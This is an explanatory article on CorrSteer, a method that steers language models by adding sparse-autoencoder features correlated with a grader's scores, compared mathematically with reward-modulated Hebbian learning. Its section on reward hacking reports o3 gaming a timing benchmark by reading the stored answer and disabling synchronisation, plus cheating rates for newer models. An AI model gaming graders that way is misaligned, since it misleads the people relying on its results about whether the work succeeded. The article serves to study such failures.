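# Steering language models by reward-correlated activations: a comparison with Hebbian learning and the risk of reward hacking

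## Steering, reward and Hebbian learning: the terms needed

Outcome-correlated steering is a way to improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice exam questions, and a grader scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program records which of the model's internal features are active during each answer, then finds the features that tended to be more active in right answers than in wrong ones. After that, it adds a fixed amount of those features to the model's internal state whenever the model writes. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) did this to Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, using 4,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 55.5% on average over five runs, and each full run took about nine minutes on one graphics card.

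The recipe closely resembles an older idea from neuroscience, that connections between brain cells grow stronger if they were active shortly before a reward. Theorists have studied such learning rules for decades, and if the resemblance is real, some of what they know about how these rules go wrong should also apply to steering. The main worry is that a procedure that amplifies whatever accompanied high scores may amplify what fools the grader as readily as what makes an answer good.

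### Inside the model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, one layer after another. Each layer takes a running total as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. This total is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. In Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers, adding a vector to the residual stream at layer 10 changes the input to all the later layers. This makes the stream a convenient place to intervene.

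Reading the stream is harder than writing to it. A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so a single number often helps represent several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, cites superposition as the reason for passing activations through a sparse autoencoder before trying to interpret them.

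A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which its makers train separately. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of strengths, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each strength and rebuilds the original activation *x*, approximately, as a weighted sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

The *d*'s are the directions, which stay fixed after training. The *a*'s are their strengths, which vary from token to token, and *b* is a constant offset. A feature is a direction together with its strength at each token. The robot study's autoencoder had 2,048 features and kept only the 64 strongest at any moment. The autoencoders Cho and colleagues used for Gemma-2 2B have about 16,000 features per layer, or more than 400,000 across the model.

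Many features come with labels. Cho and colleagues took their labels from Neuronpedia, a public database, which describes one feature of the model LLaMA-3.1 8B as "themes of neutrality and balance in discourse". A label summarises the text on which the feature activates strongly. It is weaker evidence of how the feature affects the model's output, and amplifying a feature with a sensible label may have no useful effect.

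A steering vector is a list of numbers, the same length as the activation, that a program adds to the residual stream while the model generates text. Researchers often build one by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on a contrasting set. In outcome-correlated steering, the contrast comes from the grader's scores. This can be done without an autoencoder. For example, one of the vectors in *RoboIRS* (2026) is the difference between a robot model's average activations in successful and in failed runs, with at most ten runs of each kind per task. *SteerAct* (2026) describes a method that instead picks the single autoencoder feature whose activity over time best separates a robot's successes from its failures. Cho and colleagues rank features by their correlation with the outcome score, the number the grader gives, and add the top-ranked features' directions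 to the stream. They set the steering coefficient, which is how strongly each direction is added, to the feature's average strength in successful answers.

### Learning with gradients, and steering without them

The usual way to improve a model is to change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes activations from tokens. Training does this with gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change in each weight would change some measure of error. To compute it, the training software first runs the model forwards, from tokens to predictions, and then runs a backward pass, which carries the error from the output back through the layers.

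*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) derives a simple form for the gradient at the model's last layer when training on example text. For each token, the gradient is an error signal multiplied by the activation that entered the layer. The error signal is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the token that came next. For earlier layers, the software uses the backward pass to trace how a change would pass through all the layers above.

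Reinforcement learning uses the same method when there is a score but no example answer to copy. Typically the model writes several answers to a question and a grader scores them. The update then makes the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse answers less likely. It doesn't require knowing how the grader arrived at a score, because the score only sets the size and direction of each answer's effect on the weights. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

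Outcome-correlated steering does not change the model's weights. The program runs the model forward, keeps running statistics on features and scores, and computes the correlations between them, without a backward pass. An operator can restore the original model by no longer adding the steering vector.

The procedure is "gradient-free" only in this narrow sense. Gradient training produced both the model, including whatever the features pick out, and the autoencoder, which determines the directions available for steering. Cho and colleagues relied on two existing collections of autoencoders, Gemma Scope and LLaMA Scope, and they list this dependence among the method's limitations. It is more accurate to say that steering selects among the products of earlier gradient training, and that this selection takes little compute.

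### Hebbian learning and the third factor

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The usual slogan is "cells that fire together wire together". A Hebbian rule therefore has two factors, activity before the connection (presynaptic) and activity after it (postsynaptic). Neither factor measures whether the result was good. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) uses the example of an animal in a maze to show why this omission matters.

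An animal walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left at the junction, towards food at the end of the left arm. As it turns, two groups of cells are active. One, in the hippocampus, represents the junction. The other, perhaps in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, represents turning left. Hebb's rule strengthens the connections from the first group to the second. It would do the same if the left arm were empty, so an animal with only this rule would become more and more likely to repeat whichever turn it happened to make.

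The remedy is a third factor, a signal of success. The leading candidate for carrying it is the chemical dopamine, because dopamine cells send branches to many brain areas and respond to rewards and to cues that predict them. A connection now changes only if the cells on both sides were active and the success signal also arrives. The connections from the junction cells to the "turn right" cells receive the same dopamine but don't change, because the "turn right" cells were silent. The signal can be crude and identical everywhere, because local activity determines which connections respond to it. Frémaux and Gerstner's maze is a schematic illustration, not an experiment, but rules of this kind are still in use. In *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, connections from the cortex to the striatum change according to activity on both sides and the amount of dopamine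 relative to its baseline.

Timing is a problem because nerve cells fire on a scale of milliseconds and the food comes well after the turn. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard answer. Joint activity sets a temporary flag at the connection, called the eligibility trace, which changes nothing by itself and soon fades. If the third factor arrives before the trace fades, the connection changes. A negative third factor, for instance when the reward is smaller than the animal expected, can weaken the connection. Such rules are called three-factor or neo-Hebbian rules, and Gerstner and colleagues trace them back to at least the 1960s.

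Part of their appeal is that they are local. According to *AutoHebb* (2026), each connection uses only quantities available at that connection, including the broadcast signal, and needs no error sent back through the network. Standard gradient training instead needs a separate error signal for every neuron, and computing those signals requires a finely tuned return path from the output.

The same simplicity makes credit assignment harder, which is the problem of working out which earlier events caused an outcome. In the maze, the animal may have sniffed at the wall just before it turned. If the flags from the sniffing are still up when the food arrives, those connections grow stronger too. A survey of learning rules, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), lists the lack of "deep credit assignment" as the weakness of three-factor rules, meaning that they cannot trace an outcome back through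 many layers to the connections responsible. Gradients can do this, but with a single score per answer, reinforcement learning still has little information for dividing the credit among hundreds of tokens.

Steering partly resembles a three-factor rule. A feature's activity during the answer corresponds to the flag, and the outcome score, one number for the whole answer, corresponds to the dopamine. The steering procedure strengthens features that were active when the score was high. But a three-factor rule multiplies activity on the two sides of a connection to change its strength, whereas steering looks at one feature at a time and changes no connections.

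### When the score is wrong

In practice, a score is nearly always a stand-in for what its designers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the usual examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests stand in for working code. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the score measures and what the designers want. It can be harmless for a long time. Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits misspecified objectives to get high reward without satisfying the intended goals, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes it.

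METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case of reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a precomputed correct answer. o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. The model received no reward during the test. METR thinks that earlier reinforcement learning had rewarded similar tricks and that the habit carried over.

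Newer models still cheat, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of AI models, lists cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Both entries were added in November 2026 and are averages over 25 scenarios.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained the models with a reward for a playful, "Nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers checked, this reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problems without them. Nobody had intended to encourage these words, but training made them more common because they were correlated with high scores, and they spread to conversations in which the Nerdy style was switched off. A steering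 program that selected features by their correlation with the same reward would probably have picked out goblin features too, although this is a guess.

The problem can also arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero includes a 2018 study of software that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The software had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The hospital was a confounder because it affected both how the image looked and how likely the patient was to be ill, so the two were correlated without one causing the other. Any method that relies on correlation is vulnerable to confounding, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the direction in which their method pushes a model "depends entirely on label definition".

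Three questions follow. The first is whether outcome-correlated steering is mathematically a Hebbian rule or only resembles one. The second is whether errors in the reward carry over to the model, so that a grader that scores mentions of goblins too highly produces a model that mentions them more often. The third, which arises even with a perfect grader, is whether credit goes to the features that caused the success or whether much of it goes to features that were merely active at the time. The evidence is mostly indirect. No study appears to have measured reward hacking in outcome-correlated steering, so the answers have to come from mathematics, steering experiments designed to measure something else, and the effects of reward on other learners, both artificial and living.

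## How outcome-correlated steering is computed

Cho and colleagues presented CorrSteer, their version of outcome-correlated steering, at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. The calculation needs only sums, products and square roots, so a small case is easy to work through by hand.

### From answers to correlations

The program needs a set of prompts, usually 4,000, and a grader. The unsteered model answers each prompt, and the grader gives each answer an outcome score *y* of 1 or 0. The program also runs the residual stream at each layer through that layer's autoencoder and records the strength of every feature, using only the tokens that the model writes. Cho and colleagues reason that features active during writing are more likely to influence the output. This is plausible, but such features can also reflect the topic of the question. Biology features, for example, will often stay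 active while the model answers a prompt about biology.

An answer may have hundreds of tokens but only one score, so CorrSteer has to pool each feature's strengths into a single number, *z*. It normally takes the maximum. A feature with strengths 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0 over five tokens gets *z* = 9, whereas the mean would be 1.8. Most features are inactive on most tokens, so over a long answer the mean can be close to zero even for a feature that was briefly very active. On multiple-choice tests the model writes a single token, so the maximum and the mean are the same.

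For each feature, the program now has one pooled strength and one score per answer. It computes the Pearson correlation between them:

*r* = Cov(*z*, *y*) / √(Var(*z*) × Var(*y*))

The covariance, Cov(*z*, *y*), is positive when the feature tends to be stronger in higher-scoring answers. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two variances gives *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1 regardless of how strong the feature normally is. When scores are either 0 or 1, *r* depends on the difference between the feature's average strength in successes and in failures, relative to how much its strength varies overall.

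The obvious way to compute this is to store every strength and process them all at the end. Gemma-2 2B has about 16,000 features in each of the 25 layers that Cho and colleagues steer, so 4,000 answers would produce about 1.6 billion numbers. (They leave out the first layer because they found mostly spurious correlations there.) CorrSteer keeps running sums instead. For each feature it stores Σ*z*, Σ*z*² and Σ*zy*, and for all features together it stores the number of answers *n*, Σ*y* and Σ*y*². After each batch of answers the program updates the sums and discards the activations. At the end it computes

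*r* = (*n*Σ*zy* − Σ*z* Σ*y*) / √[(*n*Σ*z*² − (Σ*z*)²) (*n*Σ*y*² − (Σ*y*)²)]

which is the same correlation written in terms of the sums. The memory this takes does not grow with the number of answers.

### Selecting features and adding them

CorrSteer has three variants, which differ in the features they keep:

- **CorrSteer-S** (single) takes the one feature with the highest correlation in the whole model.
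- **CorrSteer-A** (all layers) takes the feature with the highest correlation in each layer, so it can steer Gemma-2 2B with 25 features at once.
- **CorrSteer-P** (pruned) starts with the same list as CorrSteer-A and tests each feature on separate validation questions. The program steers with that feature alone and keeps it only if accuracy rises above that of the unsteered model.

Only CorrSteer-P checks that amplifying each feature improves performance before choosing which features to use, though Cho and colleagues describe the whole method this way in a summary for lay readers. The other two variants steer with features selected by correlation, without testing them before the final evaluation. CorrSteer-P tests features one at a time, so it can discard a feature that helps only in combination with others, or keep two that interfere.

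All three variants use only positive correlations. A feature with a strongly negative *r* is active mainly in failures, but subtracting its direction can cause problems. An autoencoder's feature strengths cannot go below zero, so if the feature is already inactive, subtraction pushes the activation somewhere the autoencoder cannot represent. Cho and colleagues tried subtraction and dropped it after it ruined accuracy on some benchmarks.

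The steering coefficient *c* is the feature's average pooled strength over the successful answers. With scores of 0 and 1, this is

*c* = Σ*zy* / Σ*y*

The program already has both sums, so it doesn't need to run the model again. Failures affect which features the program chooses, through *r*, but they don't affect *c*.

Finally, the program adds the chosen feature's direction *d* to the residual stream *x* at the feature's own layer:

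*x*′ = *x* + *c* *d*

The program adds each vector *c* *d* at every token the model writes, but not at the prompt's tokens. The vector is the same for every token and every prompt, whether or not the feature was already active. Because the program can compute these vectors in advance, it no longer needs the autoencoder at this stage, as Cho and colleagues point out in their conference slides.

Max-pooling can make the steering coefficients too large when answers are long. Suppose a feature's activation is 9 at one token of a 300-token solution and zero at the rest. Max-pooling gives the feature a strength of 9, and if that is typical of successful solutions, steering adds 9 at all 300 tokens. Mean-pooling would give 0.03. Cho and colleagues found that such large coefficients hurt performance on multi-step mathematics, so they used mean-pooling to compute the coefficients for those tasks.

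The statistics describe only the unsteered model. Once the program adds a vector at layer 5, every later layer receives a different input, so the features there may no longer have the strengths the program recorded. CorrSteer does not measure them again.

### Six answers worked by hand

Suppose the model writes six answers, of which the first three succeed, and the program is considering two features.

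| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | *r* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score *y* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Feature A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Feature B | 21 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 0.52 | 21 |

For both features, *n* = 6, Σ*y* = 3 and Σ*y*² = 3. For feature A, Σ*z* = 15, Σ*z*² = 55 and Σ*zy* = 12, which gives

*r* = (6 × 12 − 15 × 3) / √[(6 × 55 − 15²) (6 × 3 − 3²)] = 27 / √945 ≈ 0.88

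and *c* = 12 / 3 = 4. For feature B, Σ*z* = 123, Σ*z*² = 2,527 and Σ*zy* = 63, which gives

*r* = (6 × 63 − 123 × 3) / √[(6 × 2,527 − 123²) (6 × 3 − 3²)] = 9 / √297 ≈ 0.52

and *c* = 63 / 3 = 21.

Feature A predicts success better, but feature B gets a coefficient more than five times as large. B averages 21 in successes and 20 in failures, so nearly all of its coefficient reflects activation that is present regardless of the score. CorrSteer-S would select only A, as would CorrSteer-A if both features were in the same layer. If they were in different layers and each ranked first in its own, CorrSteer-A would add both and push much harder along B's direction.

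The same thing happens with real features. For MMLU, Cho and colleagues list a feature in layer 18 with a correlation of 0.376 and a coefficient of 4.8, and one in layer 24 with a correlation of 0.367 and a coefficient of 36.1. Part of this difference may arise because the residual stream tends to grow in magnitude from layer to layer, as Cho, Wu and Koshiyama note in *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so the same coefficient is a smaller relative push in a later layer. But this growth can't explain why the feature chosen in layer 17, with a correlation of only 0.294, has a coefficient of 9.8, about twice that of the feature in layer 18.

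### What counts as a success

The formulas are the same for every task. What changes is the grader, and Cho and colleagues used several kinds.

| Benchmark | Task | The score is 1 if | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions with four options | The model writes the correct letter | 1 token |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions with ten options | The model writes the correct letter | 1 token |
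| BBQ | Questions that invite social stereotypes | The model picks the correct option | 1 token |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | The final number is correct | 1,024 tokens |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | A similarity model matches the answer to the expected one | 256 tokens |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | A classifier detects a refusal | 512 tokens |
| XSTest | Safe prompts that sound dangerous, and unsafe counterparts | The model handles the prompt appropriately | 512 tokens |

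The first four benchmarks have an answer key, but their scores still measure more than knowledge. In MMLU, a model that knows the answer but starts with a word instead of a letter gets 0. Unsteered Gemma-2 2B often made this kind of mistake, so features that help it write a bare letter can correlate with success, as can features that help it find the right letter.

For SimpleQA and HarmBench, the grader is a small language model. The SimpleQA grader compares the meaning of the model's answer with that of the expected answer. The HarmBench grader is a version of DistilRoBERTa trained to recognise refusals. Every HarmBench request is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. XSTest can reveal such over-refusal because 169 of its 315 prompts are safe ones that the model should answer. However, Cho and colleagues used XSTest only for evaluation, so a feature's effect on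 safe requests did not influence whether the program selected it for HarmBench.

The amount of data also varies. HarmBench supplied only 108 requests for choosing features, with 280 held back for testing, and GSM8K supplied 1,000 problems. According to Cho and colleagues, the method needs at least about 100 examples, and about 4,000 for stable results.

### What it costs

A full run with 4,000 examples takes nine minutes on an RTX 5090 graphics card, including loading the model and the autoencoders, computing the correlations and evaluating the result. Steering then adds less than 0.1% overhead to text generation. CorrSteer-P needs more computation because it runs the validation questions once for each candidate feature.

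This time excludes training the autoencoders, which can take far longer. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) trained their own for Llama2-7B, which took about 300 hours per layer on an A100 graphics card. CorrSteer therefore takes little compute mainly for models with published autoencoders.

### Related methods that do not need gradients

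Zhao and colleagues trained those autoencoders for a method called SPARE. When a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, SPARE steers the model towards one or the other. It labels past cases by which of the two the model relied on, so it doesn't need a grader. It reads the features at the last position of the prompt.

SPARE ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's strength reduces uncertainty about the model's choice. Mutual information can detect relationships that correlation misses. For example, a feature might always be moderately active in one kind of case and either silent or very active in the other. Its correlation could be zero even though its strength always identifies the case. Unlike correlation, mutual information can't be computed from a few running sums, and Cho and colleagues criticise SPARE for having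 to store large numbers of activations. Mutual information also has no sign, so SPARE compares the feature's averages in the two groups to decide whether to add or remove it.

Unlike CorrSteer, SPARE bases the size of each change on how strong the feature already is. It raises a wanted feature only to the average strength that the feature had in the wanted cases, and it never removes more of an unwanted feature than is present. If the target is 4 and the current strength is 3, SPARE at its standard setting adds 1, whereas CorrSteer adds 4. SPARE therefore has to run the autoencoder on each new prompt to measure the current strengths.

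Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, use autoencoder features to suppress knowledge, for instance about biological weapons. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails or DSG, compares a feature's activity on texts about the dangerous subject with its activity on ordinary encyclopedia text. The model doesn't write or get graded on any answers at this stage. DSG's measure of importance is Fisher information, which describes how strongly a small change in a parameter would affect the probability of the data. Computing it normally takes gradients. But Muhamed and colleagues prove that for the autoencoder's decoder, assuming normally distributed errors, it is proportional to the feature's average squared strength:

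Fisher information of feature *i* ∝ average of *a*ᵢ²

DSG first selects features with a high ratio between the two sets of texts. If the two sets were the successes and failures among the six answers above, this ratio would be 10 for feature A and 1.1 for feature B. DSG then suppresses the selected features only in prompts where an unusually large share of tokens activates them.

Cho and colleagues write that DSG needs additional backward computation, but Muhamed and colleagues state that it needs only forward passes, and their formula supports this. To compare CorrSteer with SPARE and DSG, Cho and colleagues put the other two methods' ranking formulas into their own procedure, with features from generated tokens and CorrSteer's coefficients. The comparison is therefore informative about ways of ranking features, but it provides little evidence about SPARE and DSG as designed, because it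 leaves out SPARE's limits on editing and DSG's test of whether to intervene.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that ranking features one by one overlooks those that rank low but closely resemble the best ones. Its method, NIFS, takes the top-ranked features as a core and adds their nearest neighbours, giving more weight to those that are more similar. NIFS can be added as an extra step after any of these rankings.

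### Related methods that learn with gradients

A probe is a small network that learns to predict something from a model's activations. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, train one to predict the error in the model's confidence in each option of a multiple-choice question. If the model gives an option a probability of 0.3, the target is +0.7 when the option is right and −0.3 when it is wrong. CORAL then uses these predictions to correct the probabilities. Like CorrSteer, it learns from correctness, using between 8,400 and 10,000 questions, but it leaves the activations unchanged. Training computes gradients only in the probe and takes less than five hours on one graphics card. Unlike CorrSteer, CORAL is based on the premise that information about correctness is spread over many neurons and that individual features capture little of it.

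*Control Reinforcement Learning*, from the CorrSteer team, replaces the fixed list of features with a small policy network. At each token, the network reads the residual stream at one layer and chooses one feature to amplify. The coefficient still comes from correct answers. After the answer, the program compares the reward with a second network's prediction and makes the policy's choices more likely if the reward was higher than predicted, or less likely if it was lower. Both small networks learn by gradient descent, while the language model stays frozen and needs no backward pass. The reward comes after the policy has changed the activations, so the method can learn from the effect of amplifying a feature, whereas CorrSteer computes its correlations only from answers generated without amplification.

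*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang et al., 2026) presents MISVO, a method that learns steering vectors directly from reward, without an autoencoder. MISVO adds a vector to the activations just before the layer that converts them into token probabilities. For each prompt, it samples several answers, scores them and adjusts the vectors to favour the tokens of the better ones. Only that last layer lies between the vectors and the output, so the gradient has a simple formula and needs no backward pass through the rest of the model. A penalty discourages large changes to the token probabilities. MISVO must repeat this process for every new prompt, whereas CorrSteer computes its vectors once for a whole task.

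Policy Gradient Steering stays closest to ordinary reinforcement learning. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, tested it on small networks that play chess, play simulated football and find their way through a grid, and not on language models. They compute one steering vector *v* from a batch of scored runs:

*v* = average of (*G* − *b*) × ∇ₕ log π(*action*)

Here *G* is the reward that followed an action and *b* is the expected reward in that situation. The last term is a gradient, which gives the direction to change the activation *h* to make the network more likely to take that action. Computing it requires a backward pass from the output to the chosen layer. As in CorrSteer, the result is a fixed, removable vector.

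Poupart and colleagues give a reason to use gradients despite the extra computation. In their grid, two routes lead from the same square to the goal, and the aim is to make the network more likely to take one of them. At the fork, the network receives the same input and has the same activation *h* whichever route it then takes, so subtracting one route's activations from the other's gives *h* − *h* = 0 at the only point where the choice matters. The average activation over the whole run does differ between the routes, but only because the network passes through different squares after the fork. A vector built from this difference reflects the consequences of the choice and may not affect the choice itself. The gradient avoids this problem because it depends on the action as well as the activation.

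If a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, its activations are identical until it picks the first differing token. CorrSteer compares answers to different prompts, so it can find differences in activations even at the first token, but those differences may come from the prompts.

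## Mathematical analysis: comparison with Hebbian rules and with the reward gradient

A learning rule that multiplies activity by reward can raise the expected reward without computing a gradient, but whether it does depends on why the activity varied. Such rules rely on noise to vary the activity. CorrSteer's arithmetic is similar, but features in a language model vary for other reasons.

The comparison with Hebb is an inference. In a summary for lay readers, Cho and colleagues describe finding the building blocks that "light up" during correct answers and amplifying them, which sounds Hebbian. But they justify the method by correlation and intervention, and do not mention Hebb on their project page. The closest published statement of the link is a slide from an MIT neuroscience lecture. The lecturer labels correlations between activity and reward "Hebbian learning", writes the rule as reward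 times the activity of one cell, and calls it insufficient for credit assignment.

### Rules that multiply activity by reward

Frémaux and Gerstner write Hebb's rule as

Δ*w* = *H*(pre, post)

where Δ*w* is the change in a connection's strength and *H* measures the joint activity of the cells before and after it. The simplest choice for *H* is the product of the two activities. A three-factor rule adds a broadcast signal *M*, usually as a multiplier:

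Δ*w* = *M* × *H*(pre, post)

If *M* is constant, this is Hebb's rule again. If *M* is the reward *R*, it is what Frémaux and Gerstner call gated Hebbian learning. Writing E[ ] for an average over many trials, the average change is then

E[*R* *H*] = Cov(*R*, *H*) + E[*R*] E[*H*]

The covariance is the useful part, because it is positive only if the connection tends to be more active when the reward is higher. The other term, the product of two averages, can be large even for a connection that is unrelated to the reward.

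Subtracting the average from either factor removes the unwanted term, and the result is a covariance rule. Two well-known families of rules do this in different places. Reward-modulated spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or R-STDP, takes its *H* from experiments in which a connection grows stronger if the first cell fires just before the second, and often weaker if the order is reversed. An eligibility trace *e* stores recent values of *H*, and the reward then acts on the trace:

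Δ*w* = (*R* − *b*) × *e*

According to Frémaux and Gerstner, the rule works properly for learning from reward only if the baseline *b* equals the average reward.

Theorists derived the other family, R-max, by asking how a randomly firing cell should change its connections to get more reward. These rules subtract the average from the activity before it enters the trace:

d*e*/d*t* = −*e*/*τ* + *H* − E[*H* | pre]

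Here *τ* sets how quickly the trace fades, and E[*H* | pre] is the expected joint activity given the first cell's activity. Only the difference between the actual and expected joint activity adds to the trace, so R-max works with or without a reward baseline.

Which average reward a rule subtracts also matters. Frémaux and Gerstner describe an animal that has to learn two tasks with different typical rewards. If it subtracts one running average over both, it learns neither. Rewards in the easier task exceed the shared average whatever the animal does, so each task needs its own average.

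Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, studied what happens when the subtraction is incomplete. The rule uses the reward and the activity *N* of the cells before the connection:

Δ*w* = *η* (*R* − *α* E[*R*]) (*N* − *β* E[*N*])

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the steps. Setting either *α* or *β* to 1 gives an exact covariance rule. In general, the average change is

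*η* [Cov(*R*, *N*) + (1 − *α*)(1 − *β*) E[*R*] E[*N*]]

If a cell subtracts 90% of its average activity and none of the average reward, a tenth of the unwanted term remains. If a connection's activity is unrelated to the reward, that remainder is enough to make the connection grow indefinitely unless something else limits it.

### The same terms in CorrSteer

CorrSteer's feature strength *z* takes the place of the activity, and its outcome score *y* takes the place of the reward.

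| Rule | Change on each trial | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | *H* | E[*H*] |
| Gated Hebbian | *R* × *H* | Cov(*R*, *H*) + E[*R*] E[*H*] |
| R-STDP | (*R* − E[*R*]) × *H* | Cov(*R*, *H*) |
| R-max | *R* × (*H* − E[*H* \| pre]) | Cov(*R*, *H*) |
| CorrSteer, choice of features | None | Cov(*z*, *y*) / √(Var(*z*) Var(*y*)) |
| CorrSteer, coefficient | None | (Cov(*z*, *y*) + E[*z*] E[*y*]) / E[*y*] |

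The method most clearly resembles Hebbian learning in its running sum Σ*zy*. After each answer, the program multiplies a feature's strength by the score and adds the product to a total, just as a gated Hebbian rule would. When it later computes the correlation, it subtracts the product of the averages, so the choice of features depends on a covariance.

Unlike the learning rules, CorrSteer divides the covariance by the standard deviations of the feature and the score. In the six-answer example, the covariances of features A and B differ by a factor of three (0.75 and 0.25), but their correlations are closer (0.88 and 0.52). A feature that barely varies can therefore rank high if its small variations correlate strongly with success. A covariance rule would hardly change that feature's connection, because it changes every connection in proportion to its covariance. CorrSteer instead keeps at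 most one feature per layer.

Pooling serves the same purpose as an eligibility trace, but does not fade over time. In the five-token answer with strengths 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0, a trace that halves with each token would fall from 9 to 2.25 by the end. If the 9 had come at the first token, the trace would end at only 0.56, while the maximum and the mean would not change. A trace favours recent activity, which is useful when causes tend to come shortly before rewards. CorrSteer does not favour later tokens, which is reasonable for text, since the decisive step of a solution may come early.

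The averages also differ, because CorrSteer subtracts one average strength and one average score for the whole set of prompts. This matches the animal with a single running average in the two-task case above. A feature that is active on easy prompts will therefore correlate with success even if it does not help the model succeed.

### What the coefficient contains

The steering coefficient is the feature's average strength in successful answers, E[*z* | *y* = 1]. With scores of 0 and 1, it splits into a part that depends on the reward and a part that doesn't. Let *p* be the success rate, so that E[*y*] = *p*. Failed answers contribute nothing to the average of *zy*, which gives

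E[*zy*] = *p* E[*z* | *y* = 1]

By the definition of covariance, the same quantity is

E[*zy*] = Cov(*z*, *y*) + *p* E[*z*]

Setting the two equal and dividing by *p* gives

*c* = E[*z* | *y* = 1] = E[*z*] + Cov(*z*, *y*)/*p*

Multiplying this by *p* gives the gated Hebbian formula. CorrSteer removes the averages when it chooses features but keeps them when it decides how strongly to add those features.

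In the six-answer example, *p* is 0.5. Feature A has an average strength of 2.5 and a covariance of 0.75, so its coefficient is 2.5 + 0.75/0.5 = 4. Feature B has an average strength of 20.5 and a covariance of 0.25, so its coefficient is 20.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 21. Of B's 21, 20.5 is its average strength, which has nothing to do with the reward. With only the covariance terms, A's coefficient would be three times B's instead of about a fifth of it.

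The reward-related part also shrinks as the model improves, because it equals (1 − *p*) times the gap between the feature's averages in successes and in failures. Cho and colleagues report that unsteered LLaMA-3.1 8B already answers 90% of BBQ questions correctly when the text contains enough information to answer them. For those questions, the coefficient includes the feature's full average but only about a tenth of the gap.

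Since a correlation is a rescaled covariance, the coefficient can also be written as

*c* = E[*z*] + *r* × SD(*z*) × √((1 − *p*)/*p*)

where SD is the standard deviation. This makes it possible to say something about a feature that CorrSteer chose for MMLU, the one in layer 24 with a correlation of 0.367 and a coefficient of 36.1. The unsteered model's success rate was about 52%, so the reward-related part is about 0.35 standard deviations. If the feature's standard deviation is no larger than its mean, at most 26% of the coefficient is related to the reward. The share can be higher for a feature that is usually silent and occasionally strong, because its standard deviation may be several times its mean. But the features chosen for HarmBench were active in a high proportion of answers. Cho and colleagues take such frequent activity as a sign that the features are closely tied to the task.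 It also tends to raise their average strength, and with it their coefficients, whether or not they are.

Cho and colleagues intend the coefficient to be a strength that the feature reaches naturally in successful answers, not a measure of how much the feature matters. They found that averages over successes varied less than contrasts with failures. However, CorrSteer adds the coefficient to the feature's existing strength. Feature B, which never exceeded 22, would end up at about 41 on average if adding its direction raised its strength one for one.

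### A constant vector is not a connection

*H* in the learning rules describes two cells, and *w* is the connection between them. CorrSteer has neither. In *Why Steering Works* (2026), the output of a steered layer is

*h*′ = *W* *h* + *b* + *m* *v*

The matrix *W* holds the connection strengths, and the bias *b* is a constant that the layer adds whatever its input. The steering vector *v*, scaled by *m*, is also a constant, so adding it is equivalent to changing *b* and leaving *W* unchanged.

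A Hebbian rule in a language-model architecture looks quite different. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) describes layers whose connections change while the network runs:

*w* ← (1 − *η*) *w* + *η* *α* ∘ (*p* *q*ᵀ)

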